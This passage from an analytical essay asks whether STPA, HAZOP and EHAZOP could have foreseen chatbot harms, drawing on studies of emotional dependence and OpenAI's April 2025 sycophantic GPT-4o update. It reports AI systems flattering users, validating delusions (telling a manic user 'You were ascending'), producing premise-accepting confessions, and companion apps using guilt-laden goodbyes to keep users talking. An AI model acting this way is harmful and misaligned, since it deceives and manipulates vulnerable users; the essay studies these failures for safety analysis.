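This is much better evidence of foresight than a reconstruction, but it is hard to score. *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018), a set of slides for the NRC, shows part of the analysis, with 14 possible causes for one unsafe control action. One cause is that the enable signal comes too late because the switch is misaligned or its setting is too high, and two others also involve delays. But the unsafe control action is opening the governor valve further when the turbine is already too fast, which is almost the opposite of what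 happened. The controller closed the valve when the plant needed it open. The slide also has no entry for a turbine that is already turning before the start. The complete list may have covered both points.

A generous judge could give this level 4, because the analysts' entry naturally leads to a requirement that the enable signal come at once, which the plant achieved by bypassing the switch. A strict judge would be unlikely to go past level 1, because the analysts identified the wrong unsafe control action. They would also disagree about the false alarms. Eleven of the 14 causes have nothing to do with a delay, but a plant would still want to know about most of them, such as a failed sensor.

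The experiment doesn't show that STPA found a problem other methods missed, although people sometimes cite the event that way. Geddes did say that two older methods would not have revealed the problem: fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to its causes, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the failure of each component. He may well be right, because no component of the controller failed. But this was his judgement, and he did not describe giving those methods the same blind test. EPRI had also picked an event of the kind STPA was designed to find.

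EPRI's engineers tested HAZOP on a different event, in which a plant shut down after losing some of its cooling-water pumps. Two communication modules in one cabinet linked the halves of the pumps' control system. One module failed, and while technicians were removing it, a dropped screw short-circuited the backplane, the board that both modules plugged into. The other module then failed too. The engineers, some with 30 years' experience of FMEA, had not listed a failed backplane when they analysed this system. A HAZOP facilitator from Rolls-Royce took them through the guide words at least twice, and they identified the failure when they considered the deviation "no signal". They already knew about the event and were checking whether another method could find the failure, so this was not a blind test. The result still suggests that guide words can prompt experienced engineers to think of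 failures they have left out.

Members of the NRC's committee liked both methods but questioned how much credit STPA deserved. John Stetkar said its table of contexts was just a truth table, and a person still had to decide whether each row was hazardous. He added that designers of emergency diesel generators had been bypassing this kind of protective shutdown for 50 years, so an engineer with that background would have known to avoid the flaw. Thomas replied that the table was only half of STPA, and that its purpose was to guide an experienced engineer's thinking.

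Stetkar's objection is hard to answer without a control group. If two engineers with no particular method had worked from the same diagram for three days, they might also have listed a late enable signal. The test shows that two capable analysts could find the cause in advance, but not how much STPA helped them. Google's analysis of road closures has the same weakness.

The account of the experiment also seems to have changed. Thomas told the NRC in 2018 that EPRI had run it about three years earlier, with "a couple students" who had virtually no experience. In the NRC transcript from 2013, Thomas is one of the two analysts. He may have been describing a later repeat in 2018, but the system and the flaw are the same. The record of who took part should be clearer for a result that people use to recommend a method.

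EPRI presented its six methods as complementary and, according to a later NRC summary, considered no single method sufficient.

### Different analysts, different lists

The result of a hazard analysis also depends on who does it. Carlucci and colleagues write that other analysts using the same sources as their STPA would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards, and they present their own findings as one defensible application. Siddique (2026) says in *The Competence Shadow* that five experienced engineers will construct five different fault trees for the same system. Both claims are plausible, but neither is supported by measurements.

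Some evidence supports the other side. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes seminars and workshops that 59 NRC staff attended. It concludes that a small team with varied backgrounds can achieve consistent results, and that the staff found real flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Its main findings don't include figures for how closely teams agreed or how many flaws they missed. NRC staff also wrote in the report that the analysis depends on the competence of the people doing it, and that they did not have a good understanding of what affects its quality.

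A small example of this variation came up at the 2013 meeting. A table on one of EPRI's slides listed how a pump system's main components could fail. Stetkar noticed that it left out valves that open when they should stay shut, which would divert water from the working pumps. EPRI's Dave Blanchard believed that the system's fault tree included this failure, but couldn't say why the table didn't. The table covered only three main components, and specialists had prepared it as a teaching example.

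Researchers could measure the variation between analysts quite easily. Suppose one analyst lists 10 hazards, another lists 12, and six are on both lists. The overlap is six of the 16 hazards found, or 38 per cent. The same figures give a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. The second analyst found six of the first analyst's 10 hazards, or 60 per cent. If the second analyst's 12 hazards are also 60 per cent of all hazards, there are 20 in total, and both analysts missed four. This assumes that the analysts worked independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Some hazards are much harder to imagine than others, so the true number missed is probably higher.

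Deciding which findings match is harder than calculating how many do. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that has several language models carry out STPA and compares their results. An early version compared labels, and reported total disagreement when the models used different names for the same controller. A later version compared words, but its match rates were 43 to 61 percentage points lower than those from software that compares meanings. Much of the apparent disagreement between two analysts could therefore come from wording. However, software that compares meanings might treat "the user trusts a wrong answer" and "the user trusts the chatbot more than his family" as the same finding.

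If results vary this much, it is better to ask what share of competent teams using STPA would have found the hazard with the information and time they had than to ask for a yes-or-no answer. A single reconstruction can show at most that this share is above zero. The share also affects how a company should organise the work. If each team has a 30 per cent chance of finding a hazard, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one of three teams working independently will find it.

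### A language model as the analyst

Engineers today who know enough about chatbots to analyse one have probably heard of the incidents, but a language model with an early training cutoff could take their place. Training data that ends in mid-2023 can't include reports of an incident in 2025. A researcher could give the model a description of the product as it was before release and ask it to carry out STPA or HAZOP. At the price Hong and colleagues paid for their analysis, a hundred runs would cost less than 200 dollars.

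The quality of such analyses is uneven. Siddique summarises several studies:

- Qi and colleagues tested four leading models on HAZOP, and between 19 and 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid.
- Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote for STPA needed correction by an expert.
- Diemert and Weber found that 64 per cent of a model's responses in a hazard analysis contained something useful.

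Newer models may do much better than ChatGPT-4, which is old by now. But a model with an early training cutoff is also old, so figures like these are probably a fair guide to what it could do. They measure how many of a model's entries make sense, not whether its list contains the hazard that matters. A list of mostly poor entries could still include the right one, along with a great many false alarms. In tests with models from five companies, Tetteh and colleagues got between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

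They also found a large difference between stronger and weaker models. They asked their tool to analyse its own design, then checked whether the results covered 21 principles for good analysis and eight for governing the tool. A pair of leading models covered 18 of the 21 and all eight, while a weaker pair covered 12 and three. The models' instructions contained the principles, so this didn't test foresight. But the difference suggests that an old model's failure to find a hazard is weak evidence that a good engineer would have missed it. A success is more informative, provided the model had no other way of knowing the answer.

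Information about the hazard could have reached the model in several ways. Developers sometimes continue training a model after its stated cutoff. The researcher who writes the product description may emphasise the memory feature because it later turned out to matter. The training data may also include published warnings, such as Østergaard's editorial on delusions. Using these warnings is fair, since an engineer could have read them too, but the model might then be repeating a warning instead of deriving the hazard from STPA. To check, a researcher can give the same model the same description without any method and see whether it finds the hazard just as often.

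Siddique argues that asking a human expert to improve the model's list can make the expert's own analysis worse. Engineers who read the model's list first tend to adopt its categories, spend their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard of their own that the model left out. His theory assumes that checking takes 60 to 70 per cent of their effort, but he didn't measure this. He prefers people and models to work separately and combine their lists afterwards. A blind test should also keep them apart, because otherwise nobody could tell which of them had found a hazard.

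### A blind protocol

The following test of past incidents uses only old models as analysts, and a small research group could afford it.

1. A researcher who will not do any scoring chooses six chatbot products, three with a later incident and three without a known one. For each product, this researcher collects only documents published before its release.
2. The same researcher writes a one-paragraph description of each of the three incidents, and of three invented incidents that seem equally plausible. These are the decoys. The researcher then seals all six descriptions.
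3. Another researcher asks the model about events after its stated cutoff, including the three incidents, and rejects the model if it knows about them.
4. The model analyses each product 50 times with STPA, 50 times with HAZOP, and 50 times with a plain request to list what could go wrong. The documents and the limit on length are the same each time.
5. Each run produces a ranked list of no more than 20 findings. A finding can include a control action or deviation, a mechanism and a test.
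6. Two judges score a random sample of the lists against all six descriptions, using the four levels. They don't know which method produced a list, and they agree beforehand on what counts as a match.
7. The researchers publish every list and score, the false-alarm counts, and how often the judges disagreed.

The decoys guard against long lists and generous judges. If the STPA lists reach level 3 for 60 per cent of the real incidents and 50 per cent of the decoys, most of the apparent success does not come from foresight. The judges may recognise a famous incident from the news, so the researcher should choose less publicised ones where possible. Fifty runs of one model are not equivalent to 50 independent analysts, because the runs share the same training and blind spots. Repeating the test with models from several developers would help a little.

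For human analysts, the cleanest test is a prospective one. Thirty teams of three engineers could each spend two days analysing a chatbot product that is about to be released, with ten teams using STPA, ten using HAZOP and ten using no set method. The 180 person-days of work would be expensive but feasible for a government institute or a large company. The teams would seal their lists of hazards, and after 18 months somebody who had not seen the lists would collect the product's incidents for the judges.

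Even this might not show whether STPA helps. Suppose seven of the ten STPA teams and three of the ten teams without a method reach level 3. If the method made no difference, chance would still give STPA a lead at least that large about 9 per cent of the time. A firm answer would require several products, and a product that caused no incidents in 18 months would provide almost no evidence about what the methods can find.

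If a team found a hazard that could kill somebody, it would be wrong to keep the finding sealed for the sake of an experiment, so the organisers would have to tell the company at once. If the company then fixed the problem, the incident would never happen and the finding would look like a false alarm. The organisers should therefore record such findings separately and ask the company for evidence that the product failed the team's test before the fix.

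## Would the methods have found dependence on a chatbot?

A definition of dependence based on hours of use would include people who use a chatbot heavily without depending on it, and it would miss a man who talks to one for only 40 minutes a night but has stopped answering his friends' messages.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, and calls it overreliance when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. It does not set a threshold for the amount of reliance, because somebody would have to decide how much comfort from an AI is too much. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) describes a similar way to separate frequent use from problematic use, based on loss of control, bad consequences and displaced activities. Under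 a definition that combines these ideas, a user is dependent if they find it hard to cut down and the chatbot is displacing sleep, work or relationships that they value.

### Evidence that it happens

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT. In the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional content, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. They focused on people who talked to ChatGPT by voice. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, even among heavy users.

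The second study was a randomised trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured four outcomes, including emotional dependence, which covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. People who spent more time with the chatbot had worse scores on all four, after adjustment for their initial scores, age and gender:

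| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.04 |
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |

These results are weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial usually provides. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.32 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 27.65, so the trial included very little of the heavy use that worries people.

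OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users, and 0.03 per cent of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI is concerned about attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Phang and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 400 million earlier that year, and 0.15 per cent of that figure is about 600,000 people. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimate may change significantly.

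Companion apps probably have a higher rate. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at first tended to still do so at the second survey. The users who were most engaged at that time spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being. The indirect effect of engagement on well-being through time with people was only about −0.02 on a standardised scale. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so they can't show which came first.

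Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged relevant to people aged 13 to 17, though nobody verified the users' ages. The posts describe emotional dependence, disrupted schoolwork, chatbots replacing friends, and guilt and grief over companions the users knew were artificial. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, studied two Reddit forums, one of them for people who consider themselves addicted to chatbots, and put 153 posts in a category for relapse, recovery and support. Both groups of researchers were looking for problems, so their work describes dependence but doesn't measure how common it is.

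The best-known case is the lawsuit *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), however, describes a 21-day randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is a good reason not to call companions inherently addictive, but harm to a small minority would be hard to detect among 183 people.

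A small share of users probably become dependent, but it is less certain how much of this the chatbot causes. An STPA analyst doesn't need to settle that question, because STPA is a worst-case method.

### From lost friendships to a usage chart

The STPA below is a reconstruction for a general chatbot with a memory feature, as its developer might have described it in early 2024. The analysis uses the control structure from the system-safety argument.

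The first step is to name the losses, which include a user's death and the loss of relationships, sleep, schooling or work that they value. The hazard is that the user's reliance on the product is crowding out other people, sleep or work. "The user confides in the chatbot" would not qualify as a hazard, because many people want to confide in a chatbot and come to no harm.

To identify this hazard, a team would have had to consider harms other than death and injury, as Rismani and colleagues did. A 2022 study by Xie and Pentina could have prompted the team to do so. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) says they found that distressed and isolated users of Replika, a companion app, could form attachment bonds with the app.

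Taking the control actions one by one gives entries such as these:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Asks the user to stay | User says they are leaving to meet a friend |
| Model | Does not encourage contact with other people | User has repeatedly said that they prefer the chatbot to people |
| Product interface | Keeps the session going without offering a break | User is withdrawing from other people and losing sleep |
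| Product interface | Sends a reminder to come back | User is trying to cut down |
| Developer | Releases a version that prolongs conversations | The heaviest users are already seeing less of their friends |

The first entry turned out to describe real products. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used manipulative replies when users said goodbye. These replies, which appealed to guilt or the fear of missing out, or role-played physical restraint, made people stay longer. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of users, reports that companions often expressed needs of their own. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him.

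Neither the operator nor the developer routinely learns whether users are seeing their friends, and the loss scenario for the last row follows from this gap in the control structure.

Suppose a developer compares two versions of its model. The new one ends most replies with a friendly question, and average sessions grow from 20 minutes to 25. In the developer's process model, people talk longer to a chatbot they find useful, so the developer releases the new version. This may be true for most users, but one man now stays up an hour later, is too tired to go to his weekly football game, and talks to the chatbot that evening as well. Every part of the product works as designed, yet his extra hours count as a success in the usage figures and strengthen the developer's mistaken belief.

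An analyst would have had a good chance of finding this scenario, because STPA requires looking for missing feedback and the gap is visible in the diagram. The analyst would still have needed to think of friendships as something the product could damage.

### More warmth, more hours

HAZOP would approach the same product through its parameters. Here the guide word MORE is applied to three of them, again as a reconstruction:

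| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORE warmth | Developer trains the model to be liked | User comes to find friends impatient by comparison | Test replies to users who prefer the model to people |
| MORE availability | Product never closes and always answers at once | User turns to it first at night and stops phoning anyone | Let users set quiet hours |
| MORE session length | Replies end with a question | User loses sleep and misses work | Offer breaks |

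The row for session length is the easiest to produce, since any software team measures how long people stay. But when people chat for companionship, no task determines how long the conversation should last, so the team may not see six hours as a deviation. The same problem affects availability, which a team might well have listed only as a selling point.

The MIT trial's results complicate the MORE warmth row, which sounds like the most convincing one. At equal usage, people with the engaging voice scored lower on emotional dependence than people using text (coefficient −0.11). They also chose to talk for longer, 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35. Longer use was associated with more dependence, so holding time constant may hide part of the voice's effect. Fang and colleagues also found that text conversations had more emotional content, so "engaging voice" is not quite the same as warmth.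 Still, a team that made the voice colder to prevent dependence might have achieved nothing. In the trial, heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text.

### The robot that offered to phone a relative

Of the two methods, only HAZOP has a published result close to this hazard. Menon, Rainer and colleagues adapted HAZOP to ethical hazards in *EHAZOP* (June 2024) and tried it on a robot for people who need help at home. OpenAI's system card warned of emotional reliance two months later.

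EHAZOP has seven guide words: MORE, LESS, EARLY, LATE, OPPOSITE, IN ADDITION and NEVER. It measures deviations from what the user expects instead of from the design intent. Participants ask, for example, what would happen if the robot acted earlier or with less autonomy than the user expected.

The robot, Ari, is a humanoid with a touchscreen. For the study, Menon and colleagues assumed that it reminds the user to take medication, suggests stretching exercises after a long period without movement, and offers to set up a video call with a relative when it detects that the user may be lonely. The participants were the paper's five authors, whose expertise covered architecture, narrative analysis, ethics and assistive robotics. Three met at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House and two joined online.

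Applying MORE to the video-call function produced seven hazards. The participants thought that people could have found four of them without EHAZOP:

- The robot's monitoring invades the user's privacy.
- The user never agreed to the monitoring, or has forgotten about it.
- The user loses the ability to set up calls alone.
- Repeated interruptions prevent the user from concentrating.

The other three came out of a longer discussion. In one, the user begins to see their own facial expressions as a problem because the robot keeps reacting to them. In another, the robot wrongly concludes that the user is lonely or bored, and the user starts to doubt their own feelings. In the third, called "robot addiction", the user takes the robot's interruptions as signs of concern and friendship, and comes to prefer the robot to people who don't seem to offer the same concern.

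This is close to the mechanism people now describe in chatbots. It is more striking because the function is meant to put the user in touch with relatives, so an engineer could easily have recorded it as a safeguard against isolation.

Menon and colleagues report that the participants considered these three hazards unlikely to be found without EHAZOP. They attribute this view to a majority of the participants in one sentence and to all of them in another. But their results table undermines the claim for robot addiction. In the table, they put a star beside each hazard that was not listed in BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots. Robot addiction has no star, so somebody could have found it by reading the standard. Only two findings were new: the user's self-doubt, and a change in how the user thinks about socialising, because the robot presents it as a remedy for something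 bad.

The participants may still be right that they would have missed it, since people often fail to apply a list they could have read. The study had no comparison group to test this. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that using themselves as participants may have introduced bias, and that they had time for only some of the guide words and functions. The published tables cover the robot's physical design and two of its three functions. Menon and colleagues propose a larger study with more varied participants and a comparison with other techniques.

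The finding may not carry over from a robot to a chatbot. A robot that interrupts somebody at home does more than the user asked for, so the guide word MORE fits easily, but a chatbot usually waits for a message. A lonely user who expects it to be warm, patient and available at three in the morning can become dependent on it without any deviation from those expectations.

### How far each analysis gets

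The robot addiction hazard in the EHAZOP study reaches level 3 on the four-level scale because it has a deviation, a context and a mechanism, but no requirement or test. The study identified 21 hazards, counting repeats under different functions, and did not rank them, so up to 20 could be false alarms. The real number is probably lower, because hazards such as deception and loss of privacy also occur with chatbots.

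The HAZOP reconstruction reaches level 2 for session length fairly reliably, but it reaches level 3 only if someone on the team understands how people become attached.

The STPA reconstruction reaches level 3 through the missing feedback. It reaches level 4 for one unsafe control action, trying to stop a user from leaving, because a developer could require that the model never do this and test it with 200 simulated goodbyes. The audit of companion apps suggests that most of those apps would have failed the test. A general chatbot might well have passed, so the score depends on the product.

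A test for the slow loss of friendships would take longer, but a large company could afford it. Fang and colleagues paid each of the 981 participants $100 for completing their four-week trial, or about $98,000 in total. A developer could run a similar trial on a new version, add a group that doesn't use a chatbot, and ask everyone how often they see other people. Four weeks might still be too short for dependence to develop.

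Counting false alarms in the two reconstructions would not be meaningful, because the analyst leaves out unproductive rows. EHAZOP's result is better evidence that a method can identify hazards in advance, since its authors weren't trying to explain a chatbot incident. However, they were analysing a different product and had a list of known hazards to compare against.

### Support or dependence

Critics of both methods can fairly say that dependence rarely comes from one bad reply. Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. At least one behaviour related to overreliance appeared in 63.2 per cent of the conversations but only 9.8 per cent of users' turns. A reviewer who sampled single messages would mostly have seen ordinary talk. The STPA table above partly avoids this problem because "keeps the session going" covers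 the whole session. A guilt-laden goodbye is an exception, since it can be judged from one reply.

Neither method gives an analyst a way to tell when support has become dependence. A housebound woman who talks to a chatbot every evening may have no friends for it to displace, and taking it away could leave her with nobody. *The User-In-Context Framework* cites a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which emotional attachment to a companion chatbot was associated with higher well-being but also a less clear sense of self. An analyst who recorded only lost friendships, or a product manager who looked only at well-being, would have an incomplete account of the chatbot's effects.

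The threshold matters because it determines when a safeguard intervenes. Nguyen and colleagues found behaviours related to overreliance in 72 of the 114 conversations, but signs of relational harm in only 12 (10.5 per cent). If a chatbot had intervened in all 72, at least 60 of those conversations would have had no signs of relational harm. They therefore recommend waiting for patterns that recur and combine.

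Detection is harder still in a general chatbot, where the problem is rarer. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, built a supervisory system called SHIELD that reviews a companion's replies for over-attachment, manipulation and encouragement of isolation, among other things. It caught 59 per cent of the inappropriate replies and correctly passed 95 per cent of the appropriate ones. If a detector could identify dependent users equally well, and 0.15 per cent of a million users were dependent, it would find about 885 of those 1,500 people. It would also wrongly flag nearly 50,000 others, so only about one flagged user in 57 would be dependent. That rate might be acceptable for gently suggesting a break, but not for locking people out.

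### When the companion changes or disappears

Reducing dependence can cause a different harm, because some users suffer badly when a developer changes or withdraws a companion chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues describe research on the closure of the Soulmate app, whose users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) reports "genuine grief" and serious mental health crises after companies removed affectionate behaviour or put it behind a paywall. In the ChatGPT survey, both heavy and ordinary users seemed sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress.

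HAZOP's guide words NO and LESS would almost certainly have led a team to the deviations. "NO availability" is an outage, which software teams plan for, and "LESS warmth" is an obvious question about a new version. The team could have gone wrong when listing the consequences. Engineers would probably write that users can't finish their work and that the company loses revenue. They would write "grief" only if they already knew that people become attached, so a team that missed dependence would probably have missed grief too. A companion company would have less excuse for missing it, because attachment is much of what it sells.

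In a small example from EHAZOP, the guide words NEVER and LESS were available, but the published results for the video-call function include no hazard in which a user who has grown fond of the robot loses it. The participants didn't have time to go through every guide word, so this doesn't show that the words would have failed.

In STPA, examining the developer's control action "withdraws a version" leads to the same finding. The action is unsafe when users rely on that version for daily support and have nobody else to turn to. The four types of unsafe control action also cover timing, which includes withdrawing a version too abruptly. This puts the entry at level 2, and an analyst would not need much imagination to reach it.

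A team that found both hazards would see that they conflict. Making the model less affectionate may protect future users, but it is also the "LESS warmth" deviation for people who are already attached. Zhu and colleagues cite research on distress from abrupt refusals, so a safety rule can itself hurt someone. The best requirement may cover the speed of a change as well as its direction. Namvarpour and colleagues describe proposals for advance notice, help with the transition and a way for users to keep their conversation histories. A developer could include all three in an update plan, though there is little evidence yet on how much they would help.

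### Tests that came afterwards

In October 2025, more than a year after its warning, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. It had also started reminding users to take breaks during long sessions.

The test uses more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and automated graders check each reply against OpenAI's description of good behaviour. The updated GPT-5 complied 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the version released in August. OpenAI had said that the August version showed meaningful improvements in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Both claims can be true, because OpenAI chose hard conversations for the test and its earlier claim compared GPT-5 with an older model. But the August version's score suggests that a dedicated test could have revealed a problem before release.

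Clinicians found a smaller improvement, judging that the updated model gave 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about reliance. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time across mental health, reliance and suicide, so a score of 97 per cent partly measures agreement with OpenAI's view of a good reply.

Tests by outsiders have limits too. Ben-Zion and colleagues wrote 100 prompts for SHIELD, and they describe having only a single reply to each as a significant constraint. Five models gave inappropriate replies to between 10 and 16 per cent of the prompts, but the test can't show what happens over a month of use.

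OpenAI has since described new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In separate work on risks that become clear only over time, it says it is concentrating on self-harm and harm to others, which leaves out reliance. Even long simulated conversations involve no real users, so they can't show whether a user's friendships suffer.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how difficult it is to write a good reply to a user who says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model answers that it wants to add to what people give the user, not replace them, and that the user deserves connection with others too. Then it asks what makes talking to it feel easier than talking to people. The question may help the user reflect, but it also gives them a reason to keep talking to the chatbot.

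## Would they have found the reinforcement of delusions?

A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite good evidence against it. A chatbot reinforces a delusion when its replies make the person more certain of it or add to it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that was unusually quick to agree with people, withdrew it within days, and published two accounts of what went wrong. Companies rarely describe a release decision in this much detail, so the update is a useful case for testing both methods.

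### The April 2025 update

The model was GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default at the time. OpenAI trained updates to it partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For the April update, engineers added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

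Engineers produced many candidate versions. Employees called the winning one HH, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. OpenAI ran these checks before releasing it:

| Check | What it measured | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
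| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred it and came back more often |
| Expert testers | How the model feels in use | Slightly "off" |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The A/B test judged HH largely by whether users liked it, and OpenAI had just trained HH partly on whether users liked its replies. If approval was a poor guide to what helps people, the training and the test would both err in the same direction. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure and would not count such a test as an independent check.

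It is unclear how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But The New York Times reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if nobody reported the problem as a formal finding.

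OpenAI then chose to go by the good figures rather than some testers' impressions. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither account names the person who gave final approval.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

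The rollback depended on people noticing the flattery and disliking it. A user whose delusion ChatGPT had confirmed would have had less reason to complain. In March, OpenAI's executives received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Sam Altman, the chief executive, asked colleagues to look into the emails. The company therefore had some feedback about the hazard a month before the release, but from people who were delighted with the product.

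The restored version, which employees called GG, dated from late March. Altman soon wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI went back to it anyway, because restoring an older version would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

### Jacob Irwin's theory

The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025) describes the case of Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old man on the autism spectrum. He had no previous diagnosis of mental illness when he began discussing faster-than-light travel with ChatGPT in March 2025. He asked it to find flaws in his theory, and by May it had told him the theory was sound.

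Irwin wasn't sleeping or eating much, and he asked ChatGPT whether he was unwell. It replied, "Not by any clinical standard." When he said his mother thought he was acting crazy, it told him, "You were ascending." On 26 May his mother took him to hospital, where staff diagnosed a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms and recorded delusions of grandeur. He later spent 17 days in hospital and lost his job.

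The messages and the diagnosis are well established, since the newspaper reviewed Irwin's conversations from 1 May and cites the medical assessment, but it is not established that ChatGPT caused the episode. He had been through a painful break-up some months earlier, and mania could have caused the long conversations rather than resulted from them. Irwin says he would have asked his mother for help if ChatGPT had confirmed his fears, which is plausible but impossible to check.

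The "admission" in the headline is weak evidence. Irwin's mother asked ChatGPT to report "what went wrong", and it produced an eloquent confession. A sycophantic model tends to accept the premise of a question, so it might have produced a confession regardless of what had happened.

The conversations in May also took place after OpenAI had withdrawn HH. Irwin was probably talking to GG, though the article doesn't name the version. The April update therefore can't explain his case, which is evidence about sycophancy in ChatGPT generally. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it probably accounts for few of these crises.

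### Five agreements

A feedback loop can form when the user takes the model's agreement as evidence, becomes more confident, and writes a more confident message. The model then agrees with that message too.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that his theory of physics is right, which is odds of 1 to 99. He describes it to a chatbot and the chatbot agrees. If it agreed with 90 per cent of correct theories and only 30 per cent of wrong ones, its agreement would triple the odds. He asks about the theory in five different ways, gets five agreements, and triples the odds each time:

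| Agreements | Odds that he is right | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |

His arithmetic is correct, but his assumptions about the chatbot are wrong. If it agrees with 90 per cent of theories whether they are right or wrong, its agreement is no evidence and his confidence should still be 1 per cent. Even if it could tell good theories from bad, five answers from one model in one conversation would not be independent opinions, so he should probably have stopped near 3 per cent.

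Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a more careful version of this loop. The simulated user starts out 50 per cent confident in a false claim. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot answers with one of two relevant facts, each of which has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic one picks, or invents, whatever best supports her stated opinion. The user reasons perfectly, except that she assumes the chatbot is impartial.

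Each fact multiplies or divides the simulated user's odds on the false claim by 1.5, so she reaches 99 per cent belief in it once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Very few users reached 99 per cent with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one round out of ten produced significantly more false certainty than the impartial one. The simulation shows that the loop doesn't require stupidity or illness, but it can't show how often real people fall into it.

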